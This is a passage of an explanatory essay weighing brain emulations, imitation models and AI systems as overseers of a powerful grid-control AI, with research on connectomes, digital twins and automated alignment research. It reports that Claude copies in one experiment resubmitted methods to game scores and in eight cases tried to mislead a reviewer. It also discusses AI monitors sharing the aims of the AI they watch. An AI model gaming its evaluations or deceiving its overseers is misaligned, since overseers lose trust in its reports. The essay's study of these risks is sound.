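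The fly model is the most impressive of these. Philip Shiu and colleagues built it from the map of a female fly's brain and published it in 2024. They treated each neuron as a simple unit that fires when its combined input is high enough. They adjusted only one number, which set the strength of every synapse, so that a well-understood feeding circuit responded correctly. Then they activated taste and touch neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 91 per cent of 164 predictions were right.

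The score is remarkable for such a crude model, and it suggests that wiring alone determines much of what a fly's brain does. But the simulated neurons were silent until the researchers stimulated them, and the model could not learn. It also covered only two fairly automatic behaviours, leaving out others such as flight, fighting and courtship song.

Smaller nervous systems are not always easier to copy. Researchers have had a map of the roundworm's nervous system since 1986, but the worm bends so much that nobody has recorded more than about half of its neurons at once. One team activated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often didn't travel as researchers would expect from the map, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

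For this reason, the most useful data come from recording an animal's brain activity and then mapping the same brain. A collaboration between Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva for about two hours, while the fish responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. AI models trained on those recordings can predict the fish's brain activity a moment ahead, but they do worse over longer periods and don't yet use the brain's wiring. Schons expected the full map of this fish's brain in 2026.

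The MICrONS consortium similarly recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex for nearly 20 hours over six days, and then imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. Software found 523 million synapses, but by January 2025 people had corrected the tracing of only about 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. In separate work published in 2025, Wang and colleagues trained an AI model on 900 minutes of recordings from mouse visual cortex, and it predicted how neurons would respond to videos it had not seen. This model is a simulation because it learned from the neurons' activity, not their wiring.

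The mapping of human brain tissue is much further behind. The largest human sample that researchers have imaged in enough detail to see synapses came from an epilepsy operation and is less than a millionth of a brain. Software identified about 16,000 cells in it. Experts needed more than three and a half hours to correct the software's reconstruction of each neuron, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells.

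### Companies and viral flies

Eon Systems, a start-up where Shiu is a senior scientist, claims to have gone further with the fly. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, Eon connected his model to an existing simulated body, which then walked, groomed itself and drank. The company describes this as the first whole-brain emulation to control a body and produce several behaviours. But the published paper covers only the brain model. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that Eon had not released the part that connects the model to the body, so outsiders could not check how much of the behaviour came from the brain model and how much from the software that moves the legs.

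The same question arises about the many clips programmers posted in September 2026, after the release of the male fly's map, that showed it playing computer games. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how the demonstrations worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find didn't run the full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said it was overtrained on a single piece of music and made little use of what the fly was supposed to see.

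Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. Eon seems very unlikely to manage this, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, and the large American programme working towards such a map aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a brain by 2028.

### From a cubic millimetre to a person

Scanning a human brain is mainly a problem of scale. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a gel that swells it to up to 20 times its original size. Cheaper light microscopes can then resolve the synapses, and fluorescent dyes can show which proteins are present. But a human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's, and imaging all of it at the usual resolution would produce at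 least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes) of data.

Tracing has cost far more than scanning. Wellcome expected that paying people to correct the software's mistakes in a single mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons puts the current cost of correction at about $1,000 per rodent neuron, and calculates that mapping a human brain for a billion dollars would require a total cost of one cent per neuron. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google, reduces the human work about 80-fold. If the cost fell by the same factor, correcting the tracing of a human brain's 86 billion neurons would still cost about a trillion dollars.

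Schons expects software to do nearly all of this work before long. With that automation, he estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion, and each later one tens of billions. The non-profit E11 Bio has another approach, which gives every neuron its own combination of proteins so that software can tell neighbouring cells apart by colour. It works well in mice, but viruses have to carry the genes for those proteins into living neurons. To use it on the engineer, doctors would have to infect most of her brain with these viruses before she died.

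The next step, working out how each cell behaves, is the least certain. A map shows that two neurons connect, but not exactly how strongly one affects the other or how that changes with experience. In small animals, researchers can measure this by recording the neurons. In a mouse, they can record about a million neurons at once, all near the surface of the brain. In a person, they can record only about a hundred, during surgery. Emulating a human would therefore require a way to predict a cell's behaviour from its shape and proteins. Researchers hope to learn the rules for doing this from fish, flies and worms, where they can measure both structure and activity, and then apply them to larger brains. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

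Finally, someone has to check that the result works for the right reasons. Many different settings of a model can produce nearly the same activity, so a good match with recordings doesn't prove that the settings are correct. Sandberg has proposed testing the whole process on an artificial network that performs a known computation. Researchers would disguise the network as brain tissue, produce fake scans of it, and see whether their methods could recover the computation. This would expose mistakes in the methods, but it wouldn't reveal a feature of real brains that nobody had thought to include.

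Even a working human emulation might not be a copy of the engineer. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many individuals, so the first human emulations would be generic, without any particular person's memories or personality. He regards copying an individual as a further, more speculative step. A generic emulation might still be a capable overseer, but it would lack the twenty-year record of reporting faults that is the basis for trusting the engineer.

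### Forecasts for emulations and for AI

Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons could be built within three to eight years. If that succeeds, his optimistic forecast is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He based these dates on trends and conversations with dozens of researchers, and gives them very wide margins. The human emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take another 20 to 50 years, which would move it to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. His optimistic budget also assumes that costs keep falling. At the prices he expects in the near term, the brain map alone would exceed that budget.

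Most forecasts for advanced AI are earlier. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a much later date, with the median expert expecting AGI in 2050 if it arrives this century. But the institute's demanding definition requires AGI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

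So emulations would arrive in time only if both Schons's optimistic date and one of the slower AI forecasts were right. They might be late even then, because the company needs an overseer as soon as its operators can't follow the grid AI, which could happen long before any AI outdoes professionals at everything else. The company would also need time to test the emulation before relying on her, and the first emulations might run no faster than a person.

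An emulation that arrived late could still help oversee later systems if people got through the first years of very capable AI safely. But by then people would have found some other way to oversee AI, and the emulation would have to improve on it.

### Sixteen specialists in January 2023

People who work on neurotechnology have recognised this problem for some time. In January 2023, 16 researchers and specialists met for two hours to discuss how the field could help with AI alignment. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes how they grouped their ideas into six approaches, including whole brain emulation, devices that read human values from the brain, and technology to make human researchers more capable.

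The participants then ranked the six approaches. They judged that the approaches that would have the most impact on alignment if they worked were also the least feasible and would take longest to develop. They agreed that emulation was among the most uncertain. They worried that neurotechnology depends on new hardware, which usually develops more slowly than software, and that researchers might not map a whole human brain before AGI arrived.

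This is weak evidence about dates. A ranking shows which approach people expect to be slower, but not by how many years. Participants chose which group to join, and each group ranked the approaches on only one measure, so different people judged impact and feasibility. Nobody joined the cost group, and the organisers did those rankings themselves. With only six approaches, a few different choices could also have changed the pattern.

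Participants were also instructed to rank impact as if an approach were certain to succeed, and to ignore how long alignment could wait. The rankings therefore don't account for whether an approach could be ready in time. For example, an approach with ten times the impact of another, but a twentieth of the chance of being ready, is worth half as much overall.

### Dalrymple's fast plan

The workshop's keynote speaker, David Dalrymple, a computer scientist known online as davidad, later presented a plan that he thought might produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023) records his discussion of the plan with Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and the conversation's organiser.

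Dalrymple's plan relies on the argument that a scan can ignore most of the brain's chemistry. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster. Chemicals spread too slowly to carry signals that fast across anything wider than a synapse, so fast signals over longer distances must be electrical. Electrical signals depend on voltages across cell membranes, and proteins in those membranes control the voltages. A scan therefore has to record the shape of every membrane and synapse, and how much of each important protein it contains.

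Seeing the proteins requires expansion microscopy, which is slow. The conversation includes a rough estimate of the cost:

- A brain and spinal cord with a volume of 1,400 cubic centimetres, expanded 11 times in each direction, would fill about 1.9 cubic metres.
- A light microscope can image about 10,000 cubic micrometres a second, so the job would take one microscope 1.9 × 10^14 seconds, or about six million years.
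- To finish in ten years, the project would need about 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion.

X-rays from a particle accelerator could do the imaging much faster, with about 300 specialised beamlines costing $3 billion. But X-rays can distinguish very few proteins, so this cheaper version would work only if researchers could predict the proteins from the shapes of cells and synapses. To test whether they could, they would first have to measure the proteins in many samples.

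The plan includes a sensible way to test the science before anyone buys 600,000 microscopes. Researchers would grow organoids, small clumps of human brain cells, and record their activity. They would then slice and scan the same organoids and check whether a model built from the scan reproduced the activity. One participant objected that organoids have no behaviour to check, whereas researchers could test whether an emulated worm remembers where the original learned to find food. Dalrymple listed finishing a worm emulation among the first projects he would start with $1 billion.

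The most serious objection, raised by readers of Dalrymple's argument, is that it covers quick reactions, while the thinking that matters for research takes hours or weeks and changes the synapses. Dalrymple agreed that an emulation made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. An emulated engineer in that state could answer a question about power grids at once, but after 200 hours with the AI's code she would remember almost none of it. Dalrymple thought she might still be useful if people can divide hard thinking into short pieces, each needing no memory of the rest. But an overseer who works this way can easily fail to notice that two harmless-looking routines are dangerous together.

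Other readers doubted that anyone knows which details are safe to leave out. One pointed out that worms store some of what they learn in proteins inside their neurons, and favoured finishing the worm emulation before attempting anything larger. Dalrymple estimated about a 70 per cent chance that membrane proteins would hold up the project, and about a 30 per cent chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would. He also said he was no longer pursuing emulation, partly because he didn't think it would save the world.

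### Help from AI

AI could make emulation possible sooner, and it already does much of the work of tracing neurons. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, the participants expected it to help next with modelling how neurons behave, then with getting more information from each image, and later with designing microscopes. They thought the hardest work to automate would be manufacturing and maintaining the equipment, running physical experiments, and noticing that a model lacks some ingredient nobody has thought of.

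Schons doubts that AI will shorten the whole process dramatically, because many steps have to happen in order and chemistry limits how fast some of them can go. As an illustration, suppose the work would take 22 years without AI, and AI makes 60 per cent of it ten times faster. The remaining 40 per cent still takes almost nine years, so the total is about ten. Work that began in late 2026 would finish in about 2036, roughly 12 years sooner than without AI but still four years after the Metaculus date for general AI.

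A more fundamental objection, from one reader of the conversation, is that if only very powerful AI could deliver emulations by 2040, that AI would already make the strategy pointless. Whether this holds depends on what the AI does. PATHFINDER only traces neurons, and people can check its tracing against the images, so they don't need an emulation to oversee it. The objection is stronger for an AI that designs the experiments, runs the factories and decides what the models are missing. If people had good reason to trust that AI, they would already have solved much of the problem the emulation was meant to solve. If they didn't, the company would be relying on an AI it had no good reason to trust to produce the emulation meant to oversee such systems.

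Such an AI could make her a little too ready to believe its explanations, and engineers might not notice such a small change in her character. The plan makes most sense for AI that is good at science but that people can still supervise. The company would have to use that AI to finish the emulation before more capable systems replaced it, which might leave only a few years at the present pace.

### A pause in AI development

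Governments or companies could also give emulation more time by agreeing to slow AI development. The participants in the 2023 workshop considered this, but thought it would require the whole field to cooperate, against people's financial and personal interests.

The pause would have to last about 16 years, which is the gap between the Metaculus date of 2032 and Schons's optimistic date in the late 2040s. With his wider margins, it would have to last between 36 and 66 years. The agreement would need to allow tools like PATHFINDER, or it would slow emulation as well. It would also need to cover the emulations, since a fast team of emulated researchers could design the AI that everyone had agreed not to build.

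If such an agreement held for 16 years, researchers could also use the time to work on interpretability or better methods of oversight, and some of that work would produce results within months. Emulation would have to compete with it for money and talent. The best case for including emulation is that nobody knows which approach will work, so it may be worth funding several. The workshop's summary makes this argument and warns that putting everything into one expensive technology risks total failure.

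### Whether hurrying would help build brain-like AI

Faster progress towards emulation could also make AI more dangerous. Long before anyone can copy a person, researchers might discover how the brain learns so quickly from so little data, and AI companies could use this knowledge without copying anyone's values. According to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, a technology that increases AI's capabilities more than its alignment perhaps should not count as an approach to alignment.

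This misuse is more than hypothetical, since Schons values brain models partly because they would let people study nature's solutions and use them elsewhere. The risk also varies by step. A better microscope or tracing tool reveals little about how thinking works, but learning to predict a cell's behaviour from its structure could reveal a great deal, and that is the step emulation most needs.

One reply is that AI is advancing so quickly without neuroscience that the spillover hardly matters. This is reasonable if advanced AI is a few years away, but then emulation will probably be too late as well. If advanced AI takes until 2050, emulation is more likely to arrive in time, but its discoveries also have more time to speed up AI. The argument for hurrying emulation and the worry about spillover therefore tend to strengthen together.

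Another reply is that researchers could keep the most dangerous findings secret. The workshop's participants thought this might help, but secrecy would complicate the work, and a project that needs billions of dollars may have to take money from investors who want access to the results. A more practical policy might be to fund scanning and tracing first, and decide about the rest once researchers know how much they can learn from the small-animal emulations.

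### Two dangerous transitions

Bostrom's worry about a second transition applies even if nothing leaks. Emulations could transform the economy and the balance of power, and people would then still face the arrival of more capable AI. Suppose that going straight to advanced AI carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that the arrival of emulations carries a 10 per cent risk of its own. Developing emulations first is safer only if it reduces the later risk from AI to below about 11 per cent. Otherwise, the chance of surviving both transitions is no better than the 80 per cent chance of surviving AI alone. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that emulations would have to make the second transition much safer to justify the first.

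Defenders reply that they would, because fast, numerous emulations could control the new AI better than people could. A few overseers running on licensed computers would also be less disruptive than an economy full of emulations, so the first risk might be well under 10 per cent. But it is less clear that anyone could keep the number small, because every business that wanted cheap skilled labour would have a reason to copy the emulations.

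If scanning is the last obstacle that researchers overcome, computers may by then be cheap enough to run millions of copies of the first emulation almost immediately. If they finish the scanning while computers are still expensive, the number of emulations will grow more slowly, and people will have longer to adapt. This is a good reason to hurry the neuroscience. But a hurried project would have less time to check whether its first emulation was a faithful copy, and people might be worse off with a distorted overseer they trusted than with none.

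## Imitation models and AI overseers as alternatives

If a faithful emulation of the engineer is decades away, the power company has to compare the emulation with overseers available sooner. It could train an imitation model to behave like the engineer, use AI models as overseers, or give human engineers better tools. The emulation is worth waiting for only if she could do something that none of these could.

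### Learning a person from the outside

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) proposes a way to get something like an emulation without scanning a brain. Developers would record what a person does in many situations and train a neural network to predict it. The hope is that the network learns to make these predictions by going through the same mental steps as the person. It would then handle new situations as the person would, and people could trust it for the same reason they could trust an emulation, which is that it had inherited the person's values.

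Training a model to predict an engineer could produce a mind that is smarter than she is and plays her convincingly, but wouldn't necessarily act like her in a new situation. Yudkowsky compares a system that predicts people to an alien actress, who must be smarter than the people she plays. Predicting the engineer is harder than acting like her. To act like her, a model only has to produce one plausible action at a time, but to predict her, it has to assign a probability to everything she might do.

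The proposed remedy is to give the network recordings of her brain activity, which would make her actions easier to predict. At first the recordings would run right up to the moment she acts, so the network could get her decision directly from them. Developers would then use recordings that stop earlier, perhaps one second before she acts and later ten, so that the network had to work out more of the thinking in between. They would also train the network from scratch instead of adapting a large language model, so that if the method failed, the result would probably not be much smarter than she is. But the method may need far better recordings of a human brain than anyone can make today.

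According to the proposal, the biggest obstacle is training a network to predict a person without it also learning to predict the outside world. Suppose a colleague phones the engineer about a faulty transformer, and the recordings leave out the call. What she does next depends on what he said, so the network can predict her well only if it also learns to predict him. With enough training, it might learn to reason about colleagues, transformers and much else better than she does, and it would then no longer be a copy of her. To prevent this, developers would have to record everything that reaches her, in a very carefully constructed environment. However, recordings from such a controlled environment may reveal little about how she behaves when her manager wants to hide a fault.

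Unfamiliar situations are also a problem. One reader of the proposal was sceptical because machine learning has long handled them poorly. The author replied that neural networks are rapidly getting better at this and that researchers increasingly understand why. That may be true, but the company needs an overseer mainly for situations that neither the engineer nor anyone else has faced.

The author also suggests a more modest use. A model of the engineer could run for twenty seconds at a time and warn her when she was about to take a step in her reasoning that she would soon regret. This requires much less trust, because she would still make the decisions. It would improve her judgement, but she would still read at human speed.

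### Human-like reasoning and rough copies

*Cognitive Emulation*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, proposes building AI that reasons in human ways without copying anyone's brain. For example, a chess program of this kind would play well for the same reasons that people do. Conjecture would build such systems from parts that people understand, keep track of any part that nobody can explain, and limit the systems' abilities to roughly the human range. One test of success is whether these systems could replace the people in any organisation without drastically changing how it works.

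Conjecture contrasts this with brain emulation, where people trust the copying process but can't see how the copy thinks. If the company's operators could follow how an overseer reached its conclusions, they would not have to rely on its word. But Conjecture expects developers could largely leave out emotions, values and desires. The overseer would then have nothing like the engineer's conscience, and its honesty would depend entirely on its design. With human-level abilities, it would also struggle with ideas that no human can follow.

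Readers complained that the proposal lists desirable properties without explaining how to achieve them. Conjecture had withheld most of the technical details because other companies were racing to build more powerful AI. It also conceded that its approach would be a slower route to AGI, so a company that took it would have to accept falling behind.

Low-fidelity emulation is closer to copying a brain. Its supporters would train a model on large amounts of data about behaviour and brain activity, and hope that it learns how the brain works overall without reproducing each neuron. Rao describes plans to start with rodents, recording their brains while they move freely. The methods behind language models would then be used to predict the animals' actions and brain activity. Mineault estimated at the same workshop that about a million hours of neural recordings would be equivalent to a trillion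 tokens of text, and that nearly enough data might already exist for this kind of training.

The workshop's participants guessed in 2024 that a low-fidelity human emulation would take about seven years and cost $1 billion to $2 billion, and that a detailed one would take about ten years and cost $2 billion to $4 billion. The group working on low-fidelity emulation allowed up to 20 years for a comprehensive model of a human. Participants also listed as risks a shortage of data and the difficulty of covering every relevant task. For example, training data from the engineer's ordinary working days would contain very few examples of her confronting a dishonest AI.

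### How well AI imitates particular people

The closest evidence comes from "digital twins", which are language models that answer questions as a particular person would. Developers usually make one by putting information about the person into the model's instructions. This is much cruder than training a network on someone's brain activity, so results from digital twins are only a rough guide to what such training could achieve.

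The most encouraging results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also filled in surveys. In the study's current version, Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted their answers to survey questions it had not seen, on subjects such as politics, religion and family. It chose the right answer 72.8 per cent of the time. When asked again two weeks later, the participants gave the same answer only 79.5 per cent of the time.

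Someone who knew nothing about the participants could have got 59.3 per cent right by always choosing the most common answer. The model's score was about two-thirds of the way from that baseline to the participants' own consistency.

The results were worse when participants played economic games for real money. Predictions based on interviews and surveys were no better than those based on basic facts such as age and education. The simulated people were also too rational, choosing whatever earned the most money more often than real people do.

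*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with people who had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves. The studies scored each person's digital twin by how close its answers were to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 scored 83 per cent. The twins averaged 74.8 per cent, compared with 62.9 for random answers and 74.6 for twins given only demographic facts. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.20.

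*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how a twin can score well while containing little information about its original. The paper divides each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. In four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model's predictions.

In one of the four sets, participants answered the same questions twice, and 61 per cent of the variation in their deviations was stable rather than noise. Most of that stable part was opinions on particular questions, such as an unusual dislike of coriander, and the model captured only about a tenth of it. Training models on people's answers made this worse, though it made the spread of answers look more realistic.

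Park and colleagues' better results may be partly due to the questions they asked. Ahn and colleagues' model captured about a quarter of people's stable individual opinions on policy, but less than 1 per cent on other subjects. Someone's view on one political issue often predicts their view on another. The engineer's politics would reveal much less about when she would refuse to approve a change to the grid.

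Unusual people may be especially hard to copy. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave several older models people's Facebook posts and asked the models to answer a personality questionnaire as those people would. Reading the posts did not consistently improve the models' answers, and the models often gave middling scores to people with extreme traits. The company chose the engineer because she is unusually willing to object, and a copy closer to the average would lose that quality.

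### Why matching answers is not copying judgement

Suppose the engineer agrees with a typical colleague on 990 out of 1,000 decisions, and in each of the other ten she reported a fault that he would have let pass. A model of the typical colleague would predict her decisions with 99 per cent accuracy but miss all ten faults, and she was worth copying because she caught them. Surveys have a similar weakness, because most of their questions aren't about the rare occasions when an overseer matters.

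People also don't always do what they say they would. A twin could learn from the engineer's interview that she values honesty, but not what she does when she might lose her job for being honest. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that one large set of twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers looked for.

Training a model on actual choices solves part of this problem. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. When tested on people who were not in its training data, Centaur gave the choices they made a probability of about 64 per cent (geometric mean), compared with 57 per cent for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.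 It also predicted choices well in some kinds of experiment that were missing from its training.

Centaur copies people in general, not any one person, and it may not reach its answers in the way they do. In one of the experiments, a player looks for treasure by choosing between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a different planet. Sometimes a ship flies to the other planet instead. After finding treasure there, a player acting from habit would choose the same ship again, while one who planned ahead would switch to the ship that usually goes to that planet.

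Centaur reproduces the human mixture of habit and planning. But *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that it has no explicit mechanism for this kind of planning, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it is a model of behaviour without cognition. Binz and colleagues, however, found that training on human choices made Centaur's internal activity a better predictor of human brain activity. This suggests some resemblance, but it doesn't show that Centaur and people decide for the same reasons.

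The company can ignore this difference if it uses a model only in familiar cases. The difference matters more when the monitored AI does something new, because two systems that agree on every known case for different reasons may disagree on a new one. The company could set traps for an imitation model, as it would for an emulation, to see whether the model reports faults under pressure. If it did, that would be good evidence that it would also report them in similar traps, but the company would have less reason than with an emulation to expect the same behaviour elsewhere.

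### AI overseers and researchers

AI models don't have to resemble anyone to be useful overseers. Anthropic and METR already use AI overseers that can read far more than people can, but no AI model has a record of good character comparable to the engineer's.

AI can also help by doing alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models. The ten were:

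- agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs
- giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules
- obeying instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deceiving people
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting flaws in how people measure success
- hiding uncertainty

Five copies worked on each problem for up to two days. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train the smaller model for about half an hour, and saw how much the model improved on several tests. The best methods also improved the models' behaviour on a test the copies knew nothing about.

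Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours developing each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. On three of the seven problems, no human idea improved the model's behaviour without damaging its general abilities, and a single trial might have revealed that damage. Claude's score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. For example, if random error typically changes a score by two points, the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods will look about five points better than it is.

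The experiment also tested a way to make AI research easier to check. Before each trial, Claude had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change after seeing the result. Another copy of Claude compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they didn't match. Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, Claude resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods they reported as successes came from cheating, although they warn that Claude was not trying very hard to avoid detection.

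In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on a test of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the fully trained version that Anthropic released. This gives some support to the idea that one AI could help make its successor safer, but the test covered only the same ten problems.

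All these results depend on having a reliable test. Chen and colleagues cite scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge as harder problems because success is difficult to measure. The company most needs to solve these problems if the grid AI becomes more capable than its operators. When success can be measured, Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the tests, AI searches for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

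### What each kind of overseer offers

The table compares four options. It uses Schons's optimistic forecast for emulations, the 2024 workshop's guesses for imitation models, and Chen and colleagues' hourly costs for AI and human researchers. The cost of running an emulation is based on the simplest brain model and current prices.

| Overseer | Grounds for trust | Capacity | Cost | Availability | Moral status |
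|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | The original's record, if the copy is faithful, and tests | Human ability, perhaps with a large speed-up and many copies | Tens of billions of dollars to develop, then $40,000 an hour at ordinary speed | Late 2040s, or much later | Strong reasons for concern |
| Imitation model | The original's record, if the model learned her judgement, and tests | Roughly human ability, probably faster and in many copies | $1 billion to $2 billion to develop, with unknown running costs | 2030s or 2040s | Unclear, with more reason for concern the closer the copy |
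| AI overseer | Tests, monitoring and its past performance | Very fast, in many copies, and better than people at some tasks | About $4 an hour | Now | Uncertain |
| Human team with AI tools | Personal records, professional rules and the law | Human judgement at human speed, with much faster searching and reading | About $150 an hour for each person, plus tools | Now | People have full moral status and can resign |

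A human team with AI tools is the best choice if the company can slow the grid AI down. The engineers could spend a week reviewing an important change and refuse any change they didn't understand. They would still depend on their tools to find the right evidence, so the company should use tools from several developers and have people check a random sample of what the tools left out.

AI overseers do best when there is too much work for people and success is easy to measure. For example, they can test thousands of small changes overnight for less money than any human team could. Relying on them to detect deception by a similar AI would be riskier, because the overseer might have the same blind spots or even the same aims.

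An emulation has human motives, which people have more experience of judging than an AI's, and she can be copied and work faster than a human team. She is therefore most useful when the company needs both human motives and speed or copies, such as when someone with the engineer's judgement has to review an action within seconds. The company would also need affordable computers, an emulation developed in time, and a way to employ her without seriously wronging her.

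A successful imitation model would offer nearly the same combination and would probably cost much less. It would be the better choice if the engineer's behaviour and brain recordings revealed everything important about her judgement, and if the model applied that judgement reliably in unfamiliar cases. An emulation would be better if her willingness to object depended on details of her brain that only a scan could capture. If an imitation model learned all her mental steps, it might also feel distress as she does, and the company would then have the same duties to it as to an emulation.
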